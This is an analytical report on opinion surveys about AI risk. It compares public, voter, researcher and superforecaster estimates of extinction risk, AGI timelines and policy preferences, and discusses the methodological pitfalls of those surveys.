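| make life better for the average person | 45.4% |
| allow control of nature in ways humans shouldn't have | 39.7% |
| make life worse for the average person | 34.9% |

Far more people expected trouble telling humans from machines than expected AI to make life worse for the average person. About as many people strongly agreed with the statement about telling humans from machines (20.8%) as with the one about harmful consequences (20.1%), even though harmful consequences could include almost anything that goes wrong. So concerns about what it means to be human don't always rank near the bottom of a list.

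However, it is hard to say what these respondents had in mind, because the statement covers both a long-term concern and an ordinary problem of 2025. Some might have pictured a machine with feelings and a claim to rights, while others might have been thinking of a fake photograph, or an email that could have come from a person or a chatbot.

In the survey, 59.4% agreed that AI will cross boundaries that should never be crossed, but only 26.5% later agreed that it is wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits. At least 32.9% of Americans therefore accept the first statement without accepting the second. Some presumably think that the technology is acceptable but particular uses of it are not. Others may have agreed with the first statement simply because it sounded reasonable.

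The questions on generative AI, which produces text and images, give some evidence of the second kind of answer. Among respondents, 41.5% agreed that these systems can only do what humans tell them to, a belief that also made some people in the Rethink Priorities survey confident about human control. But 65.3% agreed that generative AI should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions. At least 7% must have agreed with both statements, which together imply that a system should be held responsible even though it can only do what humans tell it to.

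Ratings also depend on whose risk is being rated. Eom and colleagues found that 48.6% of respondents chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale for AI's risk to society, compared with 34.7% for risk to the average American and 24.1% for risk to themselves. If a list includes both the fate of the human race and the respondent's own privacy or job, its items therefore differ in who is at risk as well as in the type of harm.

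Some lists include no long-term concerns. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 1,330 US adults from a probability-based panel rated the effect they expected AI to have on seven areas over the next ten years. Respondents were most pessimistic about mental health, where 48% expected a negative effect, followed by the creative arts and relations with China (43% each), the economy and household utility costs (38% each), and government efficiency (31%). Medical research was the only area where optimists clearly outnumbered pessimists, with 57% expecting a positive effect and 16% a negative one.

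The Annenberg list did not include superintelligence. Respondents who worried about it could express that only by saying they expected AI's overall effect on the country to be negative, as 42% did. The survey's other question about worry asked about respondents' own work, and 28%, or about 40% of those who were working, were very or somewhat worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI.

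### Changes over time

Comparing polls from different years is risky, even when they come from the same firm. YouGov found 85% of Americans concerned about deepfakes in 2023 and 84% concerned about misinformation in 2026. The similarity could be a coincidence, because the first question was about misleading video and audio, and the second was about the effects of technology on misinformation generally.

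AI Impacts repeated some of its questions almost word for word. In 2016, 49% of researchers thought that society should give AI safety research more priority. That rose to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. In 2023, answers were much the same whether or not the question mentioned bias in AI. The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two, which seems to have made little difference to opinions.

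Almost all of that increase happened before ChatGPT appeared. The figure changed by only two points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although the fourteen months between them included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about AI risk. Ratings of the importance and difficulty of Russell's problem, and of the value of working on it now, also rose between 2016 and 2023. Researchers apparently became more concerned while the public was paying much less attention.

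Evidence on whether public attitudes have changed since 2023 is mixed. Eom and colleagues describe the attitudes they found in October 2025 as similar to those in their 2022 survey. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September 2026, suggests that concern has grown. It reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans consider the risks of AI very serious. Both could be right, because a lot happened in AI in the eleven months between the two surveys.

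The September question covered AI's risks as a whole, so the answers don't show which ones people had in mind. Worries about jobs or hacking could raise the numbers even if nobody became more afraid of superintelligence. There is better evidence that beliefs about machine intelligence have changed. According to YouGov, the share of Americans who consider computers smarter than humans has doubled since 2022. But its technology survey showed that many people who believe this are not concerned that technology will end the human race.

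## Forced choices, rankings and political priority

In the survey behind Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, pollsters asked US adults to choose whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) doing the harm. More chose humans (52%) than AI agents (33%). Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

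Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to hurt others. The question can't quite support that, because someone who is terrified of both dangers but finds misuse slightly worse gives the same answer as someone who finds autonomous AI laughable. In another poll that month, for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), pollsters asked about the two worries separately. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried about people using the models to do harm.

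The 33% who picked autonomous agents as the bigger worry are therefore not the only Americans who fear autonomous AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so at least 40% had that concern but did not pick autonomous agents.

Quinnipiac's result shows that more Americans see the greater danger in people than in the machines, much as malicious use came first among the London researchers. It doesn't show that they worry more about near-term harms than long-term ones, because each answer can cover both. "Humans using AI to harm humanity" includes a dictator with a superintelligent system as well as a fraudster with a voice clone. Danger from the machines was also a near-term concern, since autonomous agents were already in the news when Quinnipiac asked, after warnings about agents going rogue. The two answers also overlap, as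 a criminal who sets an agent loose on a hospital's computers fits both.

### What experts choose from 24 risks

Experts who had to choose among AI risks also put human misuse first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, which produces a group judgment without requiring the experts to meet. They answer anonymously, and between rounds they see charts of everyone's answers and the reasons behind them. Anonymity makes it harder for senior figures to sway the rest, and the repeated rounds clear up disagreements caused only by misreading a question. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

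The list of 24 risks came from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. It runs from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons, unemployment, environmental damage and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The team asked which three the experts were most concerned about causing harm between 2025 and 2030. These were the most popular choices, with their places in the separate ranking by average severity:

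| Risk | Chose it in their top three | Place by severity |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | Tied for 1st |
| Power centralization | 23.5% | 4th |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% | Outside the top five |
| Loss of consensus reality (people no longer sharing basic facts) | 21.6% | Outside the top five |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | Tied for 1st |

Little more than a quarter of the experts listed the most popular choice. If every expert used all three choices, an average of just under 10% chose each of the other 19 risks.

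AI misalignment is not among the five, so at most 21.6% of the experts chose it. As in the London survey, the list splits worries about loss of control across more than one option, which makes their overall level hard to measure. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, harm from dangerous capabilities could come from malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure. An expert who feared an AI takeover could reasonably have chosen dangerous capabilities, misalignment or both. Between 21.6% and 43.2% of the experts chose at least one of the two.

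AI welfare is also outside the top five. The severity scale leaves out harm to AIs, but that can't explain this result because the top-three question didn't use the scale. Experts could choose only three risks, so even one who thought it quite possible that AI systems will suffer by 2030 would have had to put that ahead of bioweapons, mass unemployment and most of the other risks on the list to choose it.

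The two rankings differ partly because experts rated severity only in their own fields, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. An expert on privacy law could name bioweapons as a top concern without having rated how severe they were likely to be. The study suggests that well-known risks outside an expert's field may come to mind more easily, and that experts may also care about things the severity scale did not measure.

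Two features of the questions probably added to the gap. First, the severity scores are so close that only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separate first place from fifth, so a small disagreement can move a risk several places. Second, experts had only three choices when naming their top concerns, and they may have preferred to name a harm rather than its cause. Competitive dynamics, meaning companies or states racing to build AI, tied for first on severity but did not make the top five concerns, perhaps because a race does its damage by leading to something else, such as the release of an unsafe system. The study didn't test whether experts reasoned this way.

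These experts also volunteered for a long survey about AI risk. Of the participants, 163 came from the 826 direct invitations and referrals the team could track, and the other 109 came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. Their answers are better evidence of how people who work on AI risk rank the dangers than of how dangerous AI is.

### Expecting extinction without making it a priority

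Few voters make AI a priority when they choose among all political issues, rather than only among AI risks as the experts did. In a voter poll taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, which Jain reported for the magazine The Argument, 27% thought extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. These were mostly different people, as 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

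About 93% of the people who thought extinction likely did not put AI in their top two issues. The other 7% or so were 2% of all voters, or around 60 people in the sample.

In the same poll, about 7% of voters who thought extinction likely (2 of 27 percentage points) put AI in their top two issues, compared with about 5% of the other voters (4 of 73). The published numbers are rounded, so the real difference could be somewhat larger or could even run the other way. If the two answers were unrelated, about 1.6% of voters (27% of 6%) would be expected to give both, and the poll found about 2%. Voters who said AI will probably end the human race seem to have been hardly more likely than others to rank it as a leading issue.

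Only about a third of the people who prioritise AI called extinction likely, so most of them are not thinking mainly of extinction, or at least don't expect it. The other two-thirds or so presumably worry about jobs, children or electricity bills.

### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

The US midterm elections on 3 November 2026 gave pollsters an opportunity to ask about AI when voters had an actual decision to make. Most of them asked about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Lundry, who built a tracker of local ballot measures, collects several of these polls in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026). Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, adds a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC News poll from October. Arranged from the strictest question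 to the loosest, the results look like this:

| Poll | What voters had to say | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal | AI drove their vote | 1% |
| NBC News, October | AI data centres are the country's most important issue | 3% |
| TrueDot | Data centres are the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres were a "crucial" factor | 23% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
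| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |

After the election, people argued about whether AI had mattered, in good part because they quoted different rows of the poll results. The NBC exit poll and the AP Voter Poll can look far apart if one is reported as 56% and the other as one in four, but their results for "crucial", the word they share, are almost identical.

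In a poll of 1,952 registered voters paid for by OpenAI, TrueDot also tested how much the form of the question mattered. It asked a random half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. In this half, 33% counted as influenced. The 24-point gap is far larger than chance would produce with almost a thousand people in each half.

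OpenAI has an interest in data centres seeming unimportant, but that is unlikely to explain the result, because both versions ran in the same poll and TrueDot's 3% for the most important issue matches NBC's. Lundry's explanation is that many people will say a factor mattered somewhat when asked how much it mattered, but will say it didn't when given an easy way to do so.

In local votes on data centres, by contrast, the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of the 47 measures Lundry counted across ten states, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Mills and Reason each counted 41 contests, with one and two exceptions to this pattern respectively. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) writes that opposition to data centres helped shape key races and that pro-AI political groups struggled to turn their spending into victories.

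The evidence from candidates is more mixed. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio by about five points after running advertisements that called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". But Reason notes that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, which made it harder to win votes by opposing them.

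None of this is a good measure of fear of superintelligence. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, higher electricity bills came first at 23%. Harms from AI itself got 15%, the same as strain on the grid, and water use got 13%. Lundry says the election was about affordability, and a data centre was the part of the problem that people could see and vote against. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, described focus groups in which people called the buildings "soulless" and said nobody works in them, and some wondered about surveillance.

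*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that just before the election, over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence. The Cygnal poll suggests that people may oppose something without basing their vote on it. AI came last among the issues that had driven people's votes, yet when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

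### Why so few people put AI first

Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, suggest that The Argument's result arises because a danger stays theoretical until people feel it in their own lives. They note that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but make an exception for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares this to abortion. Ending the constitutional right to it was already unpopular in polls, but until the Supreme Court did so, the polls gave little indication of how much it would hurt Republicans.

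A Stockton University poll that Lundry cites fits this idea. New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. However, the poll compared physical distances, while extinction is remote mainly in time.

Distance in time can't fully explain the low ranking, because AI in general ranks low too. The 6% in The Argument's poll could include anyone worried about scams, deepfakes or their own job, which few people consider remote. Abstract dangers can also rank high. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about 3 in 10 voters in the AP Voter Poll, most of whom had presumably not lost the right to vote, called the state of democracy the most important issue facing the country.

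Competition from other issues explains more, since voters in The Argument's poll could name only two. About 4 in 10 voters in the AP Voter Poll named the economy as the top issue. The NBC exit poll let people call any number of issues a crucial or major factor, and 90% chose government corruption, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. AI and data centres were well behind at 56%, but still far above the 3% in The Argument's poll.

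Some concern about AI may also be recorded under the issues that ranked above it. Somebody angry about a data centre because of the electricity bill will probably say "cost of living", and somebody afraid of losing work to a machine may well say "the economy". Reason makes this argument about data centres. It is harder to apply to extinction, which doesn't fit under any other issue on the usual list. If competition from other issues were the whole explanation, people who expected extinction should still have put AI in their top two noticeably more often than everyone else, but they did so only slightly more often.

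A sense of powerlessness could explain that. Voters who think they can't change what happens have little reason to base their vote on it. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at the Newsweek event Mills covers that voters felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing. In the TrueDot poll, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centres themselves.

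A less gloomy version of the same idea is that voters see no difference between the parties on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which few Americans thought that either party had an advantage in handling AI. If the candidates sound alike on an issue, people are unlikely to name it as what drove their vote, however much they care about it. The local ballot measures offer some support for this, because they gave people a direct way to say no and people took it by large margins. But those voters were deciding about a building near their homes, and it is a guess that they would vote the same way on superintelligence.

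The remaining possibility is that people say extinction is likely without meaning much by it, since answering "likely" takes a second and commits them to nothing. TrueDot's experiment shows that people can answer questions about AI this lightly. When they had an easy way to say that data centres hadn't influenced their votes, the share who claimed an influence fell by about two fifths, even though people ought to know more about their own votes than about the future of humanity. The near absence of a link between expecting extinction and prioritising AI would also be expected if many of the 27% were answering lightly.

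Powerlessness would produce the same pattern as casual answering, so The Argument's figures can't separate the two explanations, but a follow-up question could. Someone who feels powerless should still describe extinction as a serious fear and say that nothing can be done, while someone who answered casually should give a low probability or change their answer when asked again. Without such a follow-up, the safest reading is that competing issues keep AI as a whole near the bottom of the list, and that some mixture of helplessness and casual answering explains why expecting extinction makes so little difference.

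AI may not remain a low priority. Reason describes data centres as practically a non-issue a year before the election and argues that even 3% was a large rise, since nobody would have named them in 2024. Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to make people care about AI.

### Wanting AI to slow down

People who don't rank AI among their top priorities can still have strong views about it. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what US companies should do about the pace of AI development. Thirty per cent said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. The remaining 23% chose another option or had no opinion.

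If the same people had also answered The Argument's question, at least seven in ten Americans would want AI to slow down or stop but not count it among their top two issues. One poll surveyed all adults and the other registered voters, about four months apart, but adjusting for these differences could not plausibly close the gap between 77% and 6%.

Other pollsters found a similar preference with different questions. The AP-NORC poll asked about the current pace of AI development instead of what companies should do, and 64% said it was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. CBS News summarized its September findings as showing that people wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's 30% doesn't really contradict that, because its strictest option was a conditional pause, not a permanent ban.

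A Fox News poll from December 2025 gave registered voters only two choices. 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). People who were content with the current pace had to pick one of these, and the word "careful" made the first option hard to reject. The 80% is therefore a poor measure of how many people want change.

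In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between control and jobs. Still, human control, which sounds like a long-term concern, rated about as high as one of the most familiar near-term concerns. That rarely happens when people have to pick a single worry.

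These preferences are widely shared, but it isn't clear how much people would give up for them. Two polls mentioned possible drawbacks. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and Fox News mentioned China. But slower development is hardly a drawback for the 77% who already want it, and neither organisation asked people to accept anything that would hurt them personally, such as higher prices or a worse product.

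## Probabilities and dates given for AGI and human extinction

Polls of the public usually ask about the chance of extinction in words, and "likely" can mean 51% to one voter and 90% to another. Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters more often ask for a number. Numbers are easier to compare, but these are estimates about unprecedented events, and the single figure that newspapers report depends partly on how the survey team combined hundreds or thousands of very different answers.

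### From many answers to one forecast

Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for the event's probability by a given year. Asking for probabilities produced later forecasts. Each person gave three answers, such as the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The team fitted a smooth curve to those three points (a gamma distribution, which can have a long tail of very late dates) to get that person's probability for every year, then averaged everyone's curves.

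The averaged curve may not match anyone's opinion. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, which neither believes. Other ways of combining the answers are also defensible. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces a second analysis of the same data, by Tom Adamczewski, with open code for trying alternatives.

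### Polls from 1972 to 2013

In 1972, according to Bostrom and Müller, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming". At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41% of those who voted said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they would need more than fifty years to do so.

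Bostrom and Müller polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. They invited about 550 people, and 170 replied. In this table, the dates and the odds of superintelligence are medians, while the figures for catastrophe are means.

| Group | Replies | HLMI has a 50% chance by | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
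| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

For all respondents combined, the median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers raised the mean by decades, and no answer could be early enough to balance them. Bostrom and Müller left out those who ticked "never", 4% of respondents at the 50% mark and 16.5% at the 90% mark. Counting them would make the dates somewhat later.

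The estimated probability of catastrophe depends heavily on who replied. People who had attended conferences on AGI gave the highest estimate and supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Weighting the four groups equally would lower the overall estimate from 18% to 14%. The most cited authors gave 8%.

Some sceptics declined to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to answer because he thought the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Bostrom and Müller then pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer, and three did. Two expected HLMI earlier than their group's median and one expected it later. These answers don't suggest that non-respondents were more sceptical about dates, but three people are too few to be sure.

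### The AI Impacts extinction questions

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and offered most of them $50 to take part. In total, 2,778 people responded, 15% of those it reached. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060. Respondents gave much later dates when asked a similar question about occupations instead of tasks.

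Nearly all participants estimated the chance that HLMI's long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each then answered one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
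| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| HLMI's long-run effect is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The last row has the lowest share, 38%, even though that question assumes that HLMI will exist. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which probably held down the high answers by reminding people of the other possible outcomes.

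The mean for the first question is more than three times the median because the answers are skewed toward high values. Half of the respondents gave 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged between 27% and 32% to bring the overall mean to 16.2%. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so a quarter of respondents gave at least 19%.

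The median shows that about half of these researchers put the chance at 5% or more. It doesn't show that they agree on 5%. Scientific American notes that headlines in January 2024 suggested they did. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention has a reason to prefer the mean, because the median would be the same if everyone who answered above 5% had said 6%. But the mean describes the typical researcher poorly.

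None of the figures shows that researchers expect disaster. In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, Katja Grace calls the "general belief in a non-minuscule risk" much more telling than the exact percentage.

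It is also unclear how much of the 5% refers to human extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges that respondents may have been thinking mostly of disempowerment or other terrible outcomes, and that AI researchers often seem more concerned about things other than extinction. So "a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity" overstates what respondents said. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a "catastrophe" by 2030. These are not estimates of extinction either, because financial losses alone could count as a catastrophe.

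Well-known individuals sometimes give much higher numbers. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. That estimate would have been an outlier in the AI Impacts survey, where only one participant in ten gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25% chance.

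AI Impacts has since published its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests another move towards earlier dates. Researchers may also have become keener on slowing down, but the available surveys asked questions too different to measure a change. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

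### Odds of an intelligence explosion

The AI Impacts survey also comes closest to measuring how many researchers believe in a singularity. Respondents rated how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct, and the median answer was "about even chance" (41% to 60%) in both 2016 and 2022.

Other questions asked what would happen after HLMI arrived. The median researcher gave explosive technological progress a 20% chance two years after HLMI and an 80% chance thirty years after. For AI vastly better than humans at all professions, which is close to superintelligence, the medians at the same two points were 10% and 60%. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but considered it a real possibility. That conclusion is right for a sudden explosion, but the median researcher thought explosive progress very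 likely over thirty years.

If HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and vastly superhuman AI has a 60% chance of following within thirty years, the chance of vastly superhuman AI by 2077 is at least about 30%. This estimate is rough because it multiplies typical answers from different groups of people.

Only about 300 people answered each of these questions in 2023, and they didn't have to explain their reasoning. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at greater length for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers broadly agreed that AI systems would go from being assistants to developing AI on their own, but disagreed about what would happen next. They worried most often about the concentration of power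 and rapid progress made in secret.

### Do the worried answer more often?

Self-selection can greatly affect these estimates. Before the talks at a public Harvard University event on existential risk from AI, the audience answered a version of AI Impacts' first extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% and a median between 40% and 60%, compared with a median of 5% among the researchers. Changes to the question and two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to attend such an event are hardly representative of any wider group.

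Critics suspect a milder version of this in the AI Impacts survey, since 85% of the researchers it reached did not take part. AI Impacts replies that its invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could have seen only the first three pages, and extinction first appeared on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. Even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people in the sample, and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the direct question about extinction, the median answer to that question would still be 5%.

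The survey's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. They are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey to promote a view on a question they had barely considered, but their estimates are also the least considered in the sample. Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, but it is harder to rule out that they thought about it because they were already worried.

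The reply is weaker on sceptics who refuse to take part, as Dreyfus did in 2012 and Thomas Dietterich did with the AI Impacts survey. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Twelve did, and two of them said they feared that the results would help campaigns to slow AI down, or would draw attention away from "systemic problems" and towards more distant dangers. Both are objections that a sceptic would raise, so refusals like these probably push the survey's estimates up, but twelve replies are too few to show how common such refusals are.

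On the "extremely bad" question, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%. If 52% of the researchers who didn't respond would also have given less than 5%, the median for the whole group would drop below 5%. That is not a huge difference in opinion, so the exact figure of 5% is sensitive to who responded. It would take a much larger difference to bring the median close to zero. Grace and colleagues also summarise a separate 2019 survey of 524 researchers from two of the same conferences, which found a median of 2% for extremely bad outcomes.

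Self-selection could also affect the dates. Sarma and colleagues point out that people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve may be more likely to become AI researchers. This bias would remain even if every researcher surveyed responded.

### Experts against superforecasters

A superforecaster is someone with a strong measured record of predicting world events. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought 88 of them together with specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, and with general experts on existential risk. After months of exchanging arguments, they were still far apart on the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the median forecasts:

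| Group | Median chance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.5% to 10% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups forecast the same outcome by the same date, so different definitions can't explain the gap. The AI experts' 3% is fairly close to the 5% that AI Impacts found for the next hundred years, especially since the tournament asked only about extinction, while AI Impacts also included disempowerment.

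Neither group is clearly more credible. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that are resolved fairly soon, such as those about elections and wars, but nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction. AI experts know the technology better but have no special training in forecasting, and some presumably chose their field because they were already worried about it. The AI experts' confidence interval is also wide enough to overlap slightly with the superforecasters'. The tournament is good evidence that informed people can argue about extinction risk for months without agreeing, but it does little to establish which estimate is more accurate.

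### AGI dates in 2026

The most recent detailed forecasts of AGI come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

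- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

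Experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives this century. They put the chance that it arrives this century at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is about half of that, or 40%. By the same rough method, the overall chance is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and it passes 50% some time in the late 2050s.

The panellists were also predicting other people's opinions, so one might think that AGI will exist by 2045 but that half the panel will go on denying it for years. A critic writing as "titotal" objected to how LEAP's first report presented a similar question, and the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record the correction. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say the world most closely matched a scenario of very rapid AI progress by 2030, which is different from giving that scenario a 23% chance.

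LEAP's experts gave a later date than AI Impacts' researchers gave in 2023, even though LEAP's milestone is less demanding because it leaves out physical work, which AI Impacts' definition of HLMI includes. This doesn't mean that experts have become more cautious, because the two groups contain different kinds of people and were asked differently worded questions.

In LEAP's comparison over time, experts and superforecasters have both raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs more. On average, experts now give an 11% chance that AI will be as important by 2040 as the rise of humans, and superforecasters give 8.5%. The two groups now have similar expectations for AI's importance and for the date of AGI. If superforecasters still think extinction is much less likely than experts do, it is probably not because they expect weaker AI.

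### Forecasts and what happened

Some of the forecasts can already be compared with events. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey estimated when AI would be able to solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". Their combined forecast, reported in the preprint by Grace and colleagues, was a 50% chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026, three years after the survey.

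A forecast of a 50% chance by 2050 leaves some chance of success by 2026, so one early result doesn't prove it unreasonable. The survey's condition about human input is also stricter than proving a theorem with AI. But even allowing for some human help, the researchers seem to have badly underestimated progress in mathematics. They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve such a problem, which can no longer happen.

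Later forecasters were divided about the same milestone. In a 2025 LEAP survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate, at least for tests of AI ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked 421 people's predictions for 2025 from a survey by the website AI Digest.

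| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
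| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

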